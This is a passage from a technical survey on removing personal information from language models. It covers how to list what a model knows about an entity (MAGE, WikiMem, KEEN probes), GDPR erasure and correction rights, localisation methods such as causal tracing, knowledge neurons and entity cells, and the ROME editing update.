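If a fact is missing from these collections, that is weak evidence that the model has not learned it. Among the 1.2 million people, Ghosh and colleagues found two with phone numbers, one with an email address and none with a home address. They conclude that the collection contains virtually no sensitive data, but add that a crawl differs from a deliberate attempt to extract private information. Developers train chatbots to withhold such details, so an open request for facts may not reveal them. The prompts and 91.5% of the content were also in English, and in the Babylon crawls, changing the language altered the results more than changing the starting point did.

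### MAGE: keeping what the model repeats

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, adapted this kind of questioning to remove one entity. Their method, MAGE, needs only a name or a short description from the person making the request. They argue that this is safer than accepting a forget set from outside, because such a set could expose the information the person wants removed or include somebody else's data.

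MAGE first asks the model about the entity N times, ten in the experiments, and extracts the names and events from each answer. Each item v receives a score:

s(v) = (number of answers that mention v) / N

For the real people in the experiments, MAGE kept every item with a score of at least 0.2, meaning it appeared in at least two of the ten answers, on the assumption that a model will repeat what it has memorised but rarely repeat an invention. The threshold also discards facts that the model seldom mentions. If the answers are independent, an item with a 30% chance of appearing in each one has an 85% chance of being kept, while an item with a 5% chance of appearing has only a 9% chance. Someone worried about a rare but damaging statement would therefore need many more than ten answers and a lower threshold.

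MAGE then expands the list. It asks about the entity again in connection with each item it has kept, and scores the new answers in the same way. For Taylor Swift, a first answer might mention one of her songs, and a question about Swift and that song might bring up the album. The result is a graph, in which the link from u to v has the weight

w(u, v) = (times v appeared in answers about u) / (times anything appeared in answers about u)

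MAGE turns the graph into a forget set by taking random walks that start at the entity. The chance of a step from u to v is proportional to w(u, v) / (1 + earlier visits to v), so the walks favour strong associations without repeating the same few. For each step, the model writes a short statement linking the two items, then a question whose answer is the entity, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. Other walks avoid the entity and produce questions about its neighbours, such as the singer Ed Sheeran. These become *neighbour facts*, which the change should leave intact.

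Li and colleagues compared MAGE's list with three others. Two were built from Wikipedia and came from the benchmarks RWKU and ELUDe. The third used the direct method from *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024), in which the model writes and answers questions about the entity, and the list keeps the pairs that the model repeatedly confirms. Li and colleagues used each list to make Llama-2-7b-chat forget the same eight famous people. The table gives results for gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the listed answers, and for NPO, a more controlled variant. The forget score measures how much the model still recalls about the person (lower is better), and the neighbour score measures how much it recalls about related subjects (higher is better).

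| Source of the list | Forget score, gradient ascent | Neighbour score, gradient ascent | Forget score, NPO | Neighbour score, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia (RWKU) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia (ELUDe) | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Direct questioning | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MAGE | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

MAGE's lists, made without any outside source, produced the most forgetting in both cases. With two further unlearning methods, they ranked first with one and a close second with the other. But the NPO result involved heavy damage, with the neighbour score falling by 0.29 while the forget score fell by 0.35. The test questions also came from Wikipedia, so the scores don't measure whether MAGE found false or obscure associations that Wikipedia lacks.

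The evidence that MAGE's list matches what the model has learned is mixed. Li and colleagues counted how often the MAGE and ELUDe lists mentioned each entity, and the two sets of counts had a similarity of 0.86 out of 1. Yet the lists shared few of their 50 most frequent entities, so a few very common names may account for much of that figure. A test on a fictional author was a better check, because Li and colleagues knew every fact the model had learned about the author. MAGE recovered at least part of six of the eight attributes in the author's profile, including birthplace, awards and books. It missed the author's gender and the parents' jobs, probably because the expansion moves from one named thing to the next and these attributes are not names. Direct questioning recovered only the birthplace and the parents' jobs.

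In another test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 label MAGE's question–answer pairs as correct or incorrect, then built forget sets with 0% to 100% correct pairs. The amount of forgetting hardly changed. They suggest that matching the model's own memorised patterns matters more than accuracy. Another possible explanation is that training on almost any text about a person disrupts the model's recall of them. If so, a good forget score would be poor evidence that the list of facts is any good.

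MAGE needed about 88 rounds of questions for a real person, with up to ten repeats in each, for a maximum of nearly 900 questions. The process also has to be repeated for every model, because models differ in what they associate with the same person. For example, Llama-3-8B closely associated Taylor Swift with her full name, Taylor Alison Swift, but Llama-2-7b did not.

### Wider coverage and longer lists

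Ma and colleagues tested how much the quality of the list matters. They trained Llama-2-7B on 20 question–answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, so they knew exactly what a complete list would contain. They compared that list with one of the same length that the model produced when questioned directly. With a variant of NPO, the complete list scored 0.53 for thoroughness of forgetting, and the model's own list scored 0.09.

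They next replaced more and more of the model's pairs with pairs from the complete list, keeping the total at 20. Most of the five unlearning algorithms forgot more thoroughly as coverage rose, and the model's general ability stayed about the same. Enlarging the list was a much less efficient way to raise coverage:

| Pairs in the list | Coverage | Rounds of questioning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
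| 20 | 0.31 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 17.4 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 35.8 |

Coverage here measures how closely the pairs in the two lists match in meaning, so 0.41 does not mean that 41% of the facts were covered. The last ten pairs took more than 18 extra rounds and added only 0.05 to coverage. Longer lists led to more forgetting, but with four of the five algorithms they also reduced the model's general ability, probably because they required more training steps. Twenty pairs on different topics are therefore better than forty that repeat the same few topics.

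Asking about one named topic at a time is a simple way to cover more of what a model knows. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) first established which facts about 30 real people two models could state correctly. An open request for triples about each person recovered 38% of those facts from Mistral-7B and 43% from Llama 3.1-8B. Asking about one type of relation at a time, such as place of birth, raised the shares to 88% and 87%.

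Both kinds of list led to complete forgetting in the tests, perhaps because the training also made the models forget free-form descriptions of each person. The wider lists did less damage, with Llama still correctly answering 86% of the questions about other people's attributes that it had answered correctly before unlearning, compared with 70% for the narrower lists. The coverage of nearly 90% may be optimistic because the relation types came from the same collection as the wording of the test questions, and no standard collection would prompt a search for an invented murder conviction like Holmen's.

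These results favour combining the two approaches. WikiMem's 243 properties could supply the topics, and the model's answers could supply the values, including false ones. Asking about each property under ten aliases would take 2,430 questions, before any repeats. Finding anything outside these properties would still require asking open questions many times.

A searcher who can read the model's hidden states can also estimate how much there is to find. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a *probe* called KEEN, a small formula that takes an entity's hidden state and predicts how well the model will answer questions about it. They entered "This document describes" followed by the name, and took the hidden state at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through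 the network. After rescaling these states and averaging them into a single vector z, they computed

f(z) = σ(θ · z)

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They fitted θ so that f(z) matched the share of questions that the model answered correctly, using 3,472 entities with about five questions each.

The probe's estimates for entities it had not seen had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the true shares in six models of up to 13 billion weights. The popularity of an entity's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32. KEEN's scores for certain entities also rose when Gottesman and Geva trained Llama-2 further on those entities' Wikipedia articles.

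KEEN does not identify particular facts, but a high score for an entity with a short list of facts could indicate that the search stopped too early. A low score is less reliable evidence that little remains to be found, because a correlation of 0.6 leaves almost two-thirds of the variation between entities unexplained. The probe also learned from correct answers to common questions, so it might give a low score to a private person about whom the model has learned one damaging falsehood.

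### When a fact counts as held

WikiMem and MAGE both score a fact by degree, such as three wordings out of eleven or two answers out of ten. Someone still has to decide what score is high enough to say the model holds the fact, and in Europe data protection law affects that choice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased (Article 17) and corrected (Article 16). It protects people, not companies, so an organisation would need other legal grounds.

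Whether these rights apply to a model's weights depends on whether the model contains personal data. According to Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, the authorities have to decide this case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic means, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. In assessing both, authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or another person.

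The phrase comes from Recital 26 of the GDPR, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. *AI development meets GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, adds that the assessment should rest on objective factors, including the context in which the developer releases the model. This probably makes the test harder for an open model to pass, since anyone who downloads the weights can run WikiMem or train a probe like KEEN. The developer bears the burden of showing, with evidence, that extraction is unlikely, according to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

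The test applies to the model as a whole and does not specify how many wordings must produce a given fact. Staufer argues that the lenient count may be enough to make a fact legally relevant, because the legal question is whether people can retrieve the data by foreseeable means. This seems right for a fact that appears in one of eleven ordinary sentences, since a curious user could easily try eleven. Even an answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on each attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once if users ask 1,000 times. The strict measure is more useful for deciding which facts to remove first, because it identifies those the model gives most consistently.

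By contrast, the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark hold, in Staufer's summary, that a language model learns statistical relationships between tokens and does not store personal data in its weights, so the model itself is not personal data. On this view, a person could still object to the training texts or the chatbot's answers, but would have no right to have the weights changed.

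The research on recall supports their description of the mechanism, since no single entry in the network holds a person's date of birth. It supports their conclusion less. WikiMem can pick out a person's true birthplace from 100 others by comparing the effect of the real name with that of scrambled ones, so the weights contain information about that person. The Board's test is whether someone can get the data out, however the model stores it.

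The test fits false statements less well because it covers personal data from the training material, whereas the complaints about Schrems and Holmen concern a wrong date and an invented crime. In such cases the right to correction may matter more than the right to erasure. A searcher therefore needs to record whether each item on the list is true, although MAGE's results suggest that an item's truth makes little difference to unlearning.

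A legal request also rarely covers everything on the list. Google grants 3% to 34% of removal requests in categories such as political or professional information, wrongdoing and material the person wrote, which together account for nearly half of all requests. The rate is 48% to 97% for categories such as crime, home address, ethnicity and sexual orientation. If authorities treated language models the same way, a politician might get an address removed but not a voting record. The full list would still help identify facts that are closely related to the removed ones but should be kept.

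Developers mostly avoid making such a list and filter the output instead. After Microsoft's Bing Copilot falsely linked the German journalist Martin Bernklau to crimes, Microsoft blocked the chatbot from using his name rather than correcting the information. A name filter needs only the alias list, and it blocks even facts that nobody has found yet. But it also repeats the alias list's errors, because it blocks answers about everyone else with the same name and lets through answers that identify the person by a nickname or a description. Under the Board's test, a filter can make personal data harder to obtain through queries, but it does not prevent direct extraction from the model.

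## Finding where those facts are held in the network

Changing what a model has learned, rather than just filtering its answers, requires choosing which weights to change, and even a small modern model has billions. *Localisation* means finding which parts of the network a piece of knowledge depends on. The main methods identify different layers, from the first few to the last, because they measure different things.

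### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find the hidden states on which a fact depends. The researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt with "Seattle", and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the name's tokens. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
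3. In the restored run, the name stays corrupted, but the researcher puts back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer.

If "Seattle" becomes probable again, the restored state carries information that the answer depends on. The size of the recovery is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(answer, name corrupted, one state restored) − P(answer, name corrupted)

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run. The indirect effect is 0.4, half of the 0.8 that the noise removed.

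Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the prompt. Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Corrupting the name lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the name's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there.

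Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP blocks recall facts while the network processes the last token of a name, and that any of these blocks could store any fact. The maps are limited evidence of where facts are stored, because the state at layer 15 includes what every earlier layer added. Restoring that state shows that the information has arrived by layer 15, but doesn't show that layer 15's weights supplied it.

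The layer where causal tracing places a single fact also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a prompt that called the tower an iconic structure. Tracing everything a model has learned about the tower would therefore take several wordings of each fact, and the results might cover most of the middle of the network.

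### Knowledge neurons

Causal tracing usually works at the level of layers. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the individual neurons behind a fact. They used BERT, an older and much smaller model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Each neuron received a score:

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄) / ∂w] dα

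Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and P is the probability of the right answer. To approximate the integral, Dai and colleagues raised the activation from zero to w̄ in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability responded at each step. A high score means the neuron contributes a lot to the answer "Dublin".

Some high-scoring neurons respond to grammar or to a particular word in the prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore scored neurons on several wordings of each fact and kept only those that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but they had adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five, so the figure doesn't show how many neurons a fact needs.

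Two facts with the same relation, such as two people's birthplaces, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Switching off the neurons for one person's birthplace may therefore also disrupt what the model has learned about other people's birthplaces.

When Dai and colleagues set the neurons they had identified for a fact to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average. Doubling those neurons' activation raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect (a 1.5% drop). The method therefore finds neurons that affect the answer, but setting them to zero leaves most of the probability in place.

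Finding the neurons took about 13 seconds per fact. At that speed, searching for all 243 of WikiMem's properties would take about 54 minutes for one person, though it would take much longer on a current model. The search would also produce a separate set of neurons for each fact, with nothing that identifies the person as a whole.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises a name at all. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

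hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

where b is a constant vector. For any one state, nearly all the weights aᵢ are zero. Each direction dᵢ is a *feature*, and many features correspond to something a person can put into words.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion weights about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Every feature then received a separation score:

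s = share of known entities that activate the feature − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that fires on every known name and no unknown one scores 1. Reversing the subtraction finds features for unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues gave each feature four scores, one for each type of entity. To find features that worked across all four types, they chose the feature with the highest minimum score. In the smaller model, the scores peaked around layer 9 of 26. The best "known" feature fired on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and the best "unknown" feature fired on the invented names "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

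Both features influence what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to the hidden states of the chat version, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities. It also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" direction works partly by reducing how much attention later heads pay to the name, since these heads carry attributes to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

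All entities share these features, so they do not show where the facts about any one of them are. They could help to check an alias list, since a name that activates the "unknown" feature, as "Michael Joordan" did, probably retrieves little. A refusal can also be misleading. Adding a direction changes no weights, so the model still held everything it had learned about the basketball player when it refused to answer. An edit that caused a refusal but left the facts in place could look like successful unlearning.

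### Entity cells

An entity cell is a neuron that responds to one entity across different prompts. Removal requests would be much easier to carry out if models used entity cells than if they used a separate set of neurons for every fact. Yona and colleagues searched for entity cells in seven open models, using 200 popular entities. They gave the models prompts about different attributes of each entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name.

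Some neurons are always more active than others, so they first standardised the activations:

z = (activation − average on generic prompts) / standard deviation on generic prompts

The averages came from 399 prompts unrelated to the entity. Each neuron then received a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The score S is higher for neurons that respond both strongly and consistently across prompts. Suppose a neuron has z-values of 9 and 11 on two prompts about Trump. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, so S is 100. A neuron with values of 2 and 18 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 8, so S is 12.5. The neuron with the highest score in the network becomes the candidate cell.

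In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and more than half a million MLP neurons, 99% of the top candidates were in layers 0 to 5, although nothing in the method favours early layers. But Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, which they acknowledge can make individual results unstable. With so many neurons, some will have nearly equal values on both prompts by chance, which inflates their scores.

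#### Suppressing a cell

A neuron may respond to a name without contributing to recall. To check whether a candidate neuron contributes, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. When they did this to the candidate for Barack Obama, neuron 10,941 in layer 2, the model's recall of facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale calibrated against its performance with unfamiliar names. Its recall of facts about Donald Trump barely changed (0.996).

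They accepted a cell if suppression caused a substantial loss for its own entity without making the model unstable. The results varied by type of entity:

| Type of entity | Tested | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 26 | 54% |
| Places | 82 | 56 | 68% |
| Organisations | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Other, mainly films and television | 64 | 45 | 70% |
| All | 200 | 131 | 66% |

The rate was lowest for people, who are also the most likely to ask for removal. The cells for George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali all failed, and the category also includes gods and legendary figures such as Thor and King Arthur. The sample included no private individuals, so the study doesn't show whether someone like Holmen would have a cell.

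Suppression is also a stronger intervention than deletion. A factor of −3 reverses and triples the neuron's contribution, which pushes the hidden state away from Obama, while deleting the neuron would only bring its contribution to zero. With two questions per entity, a successful test shows that the model lost a couple of facts, but it doesn't show that the model lost everything in K(e).

#### Activating a cell

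Yona and colleagues then tried the reverse, using only the 131 accepted cells. They replaced the name in each question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the hidden state at X to an average over many entities. Finally, they set the chosen cell to a level based on its activation when the name was present.

An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable. With the real name in the question, the model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly. Activating the entity's own neuron recovered 63.3% of those 109 answers. Activating another entity's neuron recovered 1.8%, the same as using the average state alone. Activating more neurons hardly helped, which suggests that one neuron is often enough to identify the entity to the rest of the network.

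The 63.3% is probably too high, because Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths of activation, from 1 to 200, and reported the best result for each entity. A fairer test would choose the strength on some questions and measure success on others. Choosing the best strength is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 63.3% and 1.8%, but the result for a fixed strength is unknown.

#### Aliases, shared cells and other models

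The same entity cell often responds to different forms of a name. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to one neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. This is the most attractive property of entity cells for an editor with an incomplete alias list, because changing one neuron could affect unlisted names. However, the evidence in the main experiment comes from only these three entities, and no test used a pseudonym such as Jack Back for David Guetta.

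Some neurons respond to more than one entity. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" share neuron 7,726 in layer 1, although the empire was an earlier state of the same country with its own dates, territory and rulers. Suppressing this neuron to remove facts about the empire would also impair recall of facts about modern Japan. "Madrid" shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and "Troy" shares one with Helen of Troy.

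In all three pairs, the longer name ends with the shorter one. Yona and colleagues measured activation at the last token of the name, so these cells may be responding partly to the final word. That would be a serious problem when the name belongs to a person, because relatives and many namesakes share a surname. The study did not test whether a cell can distinguish two people with the same name. Cells in the first few layers may do this poorly, because Llama-2 7B separated the two Georgias only gradually between layers 0 and 8.

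Entity cells are also much clearer in Qwen2.5-7B than elsewhere. The version trained to follow instructions kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, so ordinary further training does not erase them. In the related Qwen3-8B, only 42 entities passed a stricter filter. In other families, far fewer cells passed the suppression test:

| Model | Accepted after suppression, of 200 | Of those, passed activation |
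|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, different forms of a name led to exactly the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. Suppressing a cell in OLMo also reduced recall about the comparison entity.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined 17 models of up to 72 billion weights. They found that forcing a single concept-selective neuron to stay active degraded the output without bringing up the concept, while adding a direction spread over many neurons did bring it up. In one representative model, their measure of single-neuron selectivity fell from about 6 on the data used to choose the neurons to about 2 on new data. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the entity-cell experiment, which sets the cell's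 activation on top of an average entity state, so their result does not refute that experiment. But their result does make a test on new prompts more important.

### Why the methods point to different depths

| Method | What it measures | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Which hidden state brings back the answer | All, with an early peak at the name's last token | Middle: peak at 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL |
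| Knowledge neurons | How much a neuron raises the probability of the answer | The blank | Mostly the top of BERT's 12 |
| Known-entity features | Whether the model recognises the name | The name's last token | Around 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B |
| Entity cells | Which neuron responds most steadily to one entity | The name's last token | 0 to 5 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B |

These results conflict less than they appear to. Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where BERT forms its answer, which helps explain why they found neurons near the top of the network. Entity cells respond at the name, while the model is still identifying the entity. The models also differ, so their layers do not correspond exactly.

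A neuron can give access to knowledge without storing it. Obama's cell, like any MLP neuron, always adds a multiple of the same value vector, whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace, so later parts of the network have to turn that vector into "Michelle" or "Hawaii". Yona and colleagues also describe the cells as controlling access to circuits spread across the network.

Suppressing a cell could block many facts at once, including some that nobody has listed, which no fact-by-fact method can do. But it would leave the later weights unchanged, and a question might still reach them by another route, such as describing Obama without naming him or asking about Michelle Obama's husband. Yona and colleagues did not test these routes.

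*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified weight vectors that encode hundreds of concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely altered these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Directly damaging the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

### Does localisation show where to edit?

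It seems obvious that an editor should change a fact where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the causal-tracing effect at each layer. They then replaced the right answer with a false one using ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for making a small update to one MLP matrix, and repeated the edit separately at nine different layers. The measure of success was

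rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits did not generally score higher at layers with a stronger tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

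ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so much of the variation behind these percentages probably comes from the last layer, leaving tracing little to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact without replacing it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added only about 3 points even when the task closely matched causal tracing by making the model give the right answer for a corrupted name.

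Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers because each layer adds to the same hidden state. If so, causal tracing shows where information is present during a run, but not necessarily where an edit will be most effective. Tracing still helped to identify the name's last token as a good position for an edit. They tested two models of up to six billion weights on short English prompts.

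An override is enough to change the model's answer, but it may not be enough for someone who wants the old fact removed, because the rewrite score does not measure whether the original information remains.

### The reply from *Mechanistic Unlearning*

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agreed that causal tracing is a poor guide, but argued that other kinds of localisation can work. Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the final output, so it tends to favour those that extract and format the answer. Changing these may leave the fact in earlier layers, where a differently worded question can reach it. Guo and colleagues instead targeted the MLP layers that look the fact up.

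Their clearest experiment tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on 1,567 athletes from three sports. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden state after each layer to predict an athlete's sport. A sharp rise in accuracy marked the layers where the model was adding the sport to its representation of the athlete. They then retrained only those layers so that the model gave the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they separately retrained the same number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing, and the whole model.

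All the edits used the same sentence, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". When Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions, the models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more often than the others, by more than 40 percentage points. Classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing, but were much less accurate after the lookup edits.

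They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The causal-tracing models recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information, compared with about 20% for the lookup models. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, since there are only three sports, but guessing alone would not explain such a large difference.

The lookup edits had a smaller advantage when the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in one of the three sports, and most methods performed about equally. On a more varied set of facts, the lookup edits again carried over best to multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered almost nothing from any of the models, so the retraining test could not distinguish between them. Finding the lookup layers for varied facts required a more laborious method, because a classifier needs a small set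 of possible answers.

The two studies are compatible. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit changed the answer, which edits to many different layers can do. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer came back in another format or after retraining, and found that this depended on where the edit was made. Their result is more relevant to a removal request, although it concerns one fact about each of many athletes rather than many facts about one person.

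### Choosing a layer and choosing the weights

Later work suggests that localisation is more useful for choosing a range of layers than for finding one particular fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that the same layer was best for editing most facts, even though their subjects differed. This helps to explain why a fixed choice such as layer 6 works so well in GPT-J. The editing method *Moir* (2026) still uses causal tracing to choose one range of layers for each model.

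Whether that range is the best one to edit depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared causal tracing results with editing success across the layers of two diffusion models. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in later layers that tracing rated as unimportant. Two other localisation methods closely agreed with causal tracing in both models, so using either one instead would not have fixed the mismatch in Dream.

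The gains from tracing can also be small. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to Gemma3 succeeded 95.2% of the time when made in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% when made in the last three layers. Tracing improved one detailed measure of generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0, but a matching measure of how well edits preserved other content fell from 19.8 to 17.4.

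Choosing individual weights is harder, partly because nobody knows which weights hold a fact in an ordinary model. Comparing localisation methods with each other shows only whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would hold the facts. They continued training OLMo models with one and seven billion weights on text about 1,200 invented people in six groups. Training on text about each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. Training on other text could change all the weights, which kept the models' general abilities largely intact.

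Boglioni and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods and checked which weights had changed. They gave each weight a score based on how the method changed it, and measured precision as the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set scores higher than one from outside it. Random changes give 0.5. The best result for email addresses in the smaller model was 0.515, from SimNPO, a variant of NPO. A comparison method that they supplied with the correct set of weights reached 0.915.

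SimNPO nevertheless suppressed the addresses almost as well as the comparison method in ordinary tests. But when Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on other people's data and asked for each of 100 forgotten addresses up to 200 times, the comparison method leaked the fewest addresses. SimNPO was just as resistant as the comparison method for phone and driver's licence numbers, so imprecise changes do not always leave the information recoverable.

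Nothing in ordinary training makes a model store its facts in a random 5% of its weights, so the scores may not carry over to models trained that way. Boglioni and colleagues note that memories in such models may not be very localised. They also cite *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that successful unlearning does not depend on changing the weights that localisation methods select.

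Finding the right weights would not guarantee a clean removal, because the same weights may also support facts that should stay. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning methods the same. With every method, models that represented the unwanted and retained knowledge more separately forgot more for the same amount of collateral damage. Walt Disney and the company named after him would likely be hard to separate because they share a name and many facts.

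## Changing or removing all of them at once

After choosing which weights to change, an editor has to decide what values to give them. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method Hase and colleagues used to compare layers, calculates the new weights with a formula that also predicts how far an edit will spread to other names. MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts, and several attempts to remove a whole entity by editing build on MEMIT.

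### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. Geva and colleagues used "key" for the weights of a single neuron. In ROME, a key k is the list of all the neurons' activations at the last token of a name, and the value is the block's output, v = Wk. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

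1. Find the key k\*. The model reads "Space Needle" after 50 short random openings, and k\* is the average of the activations at the name's last token.
2. Find the value v\*. Gradient descent searches for an output vector that would make the model give "Paris" as the location. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
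3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\* while disturbing the rest of the layer's contents as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already stores, and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best least-squares fit to them, which means

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ has to minimise the squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² on the condition that Ŵk\* = v\*. A Lagrange multiplier Λ, a vector that enforces the condition, changes the equation to

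ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, so

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k\* and applying the condition gives Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). The correction is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Nobody can list the keys a layer stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. C is larger along directions that ordinary text uses heavily, and C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect along them.

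"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested the editing method ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with rewordings and questions about similar subjects. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for practically all of the edited prompts and 96.4% of the rewordings. For similar subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary further training on the same statement worked equally well on the edited prompt but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

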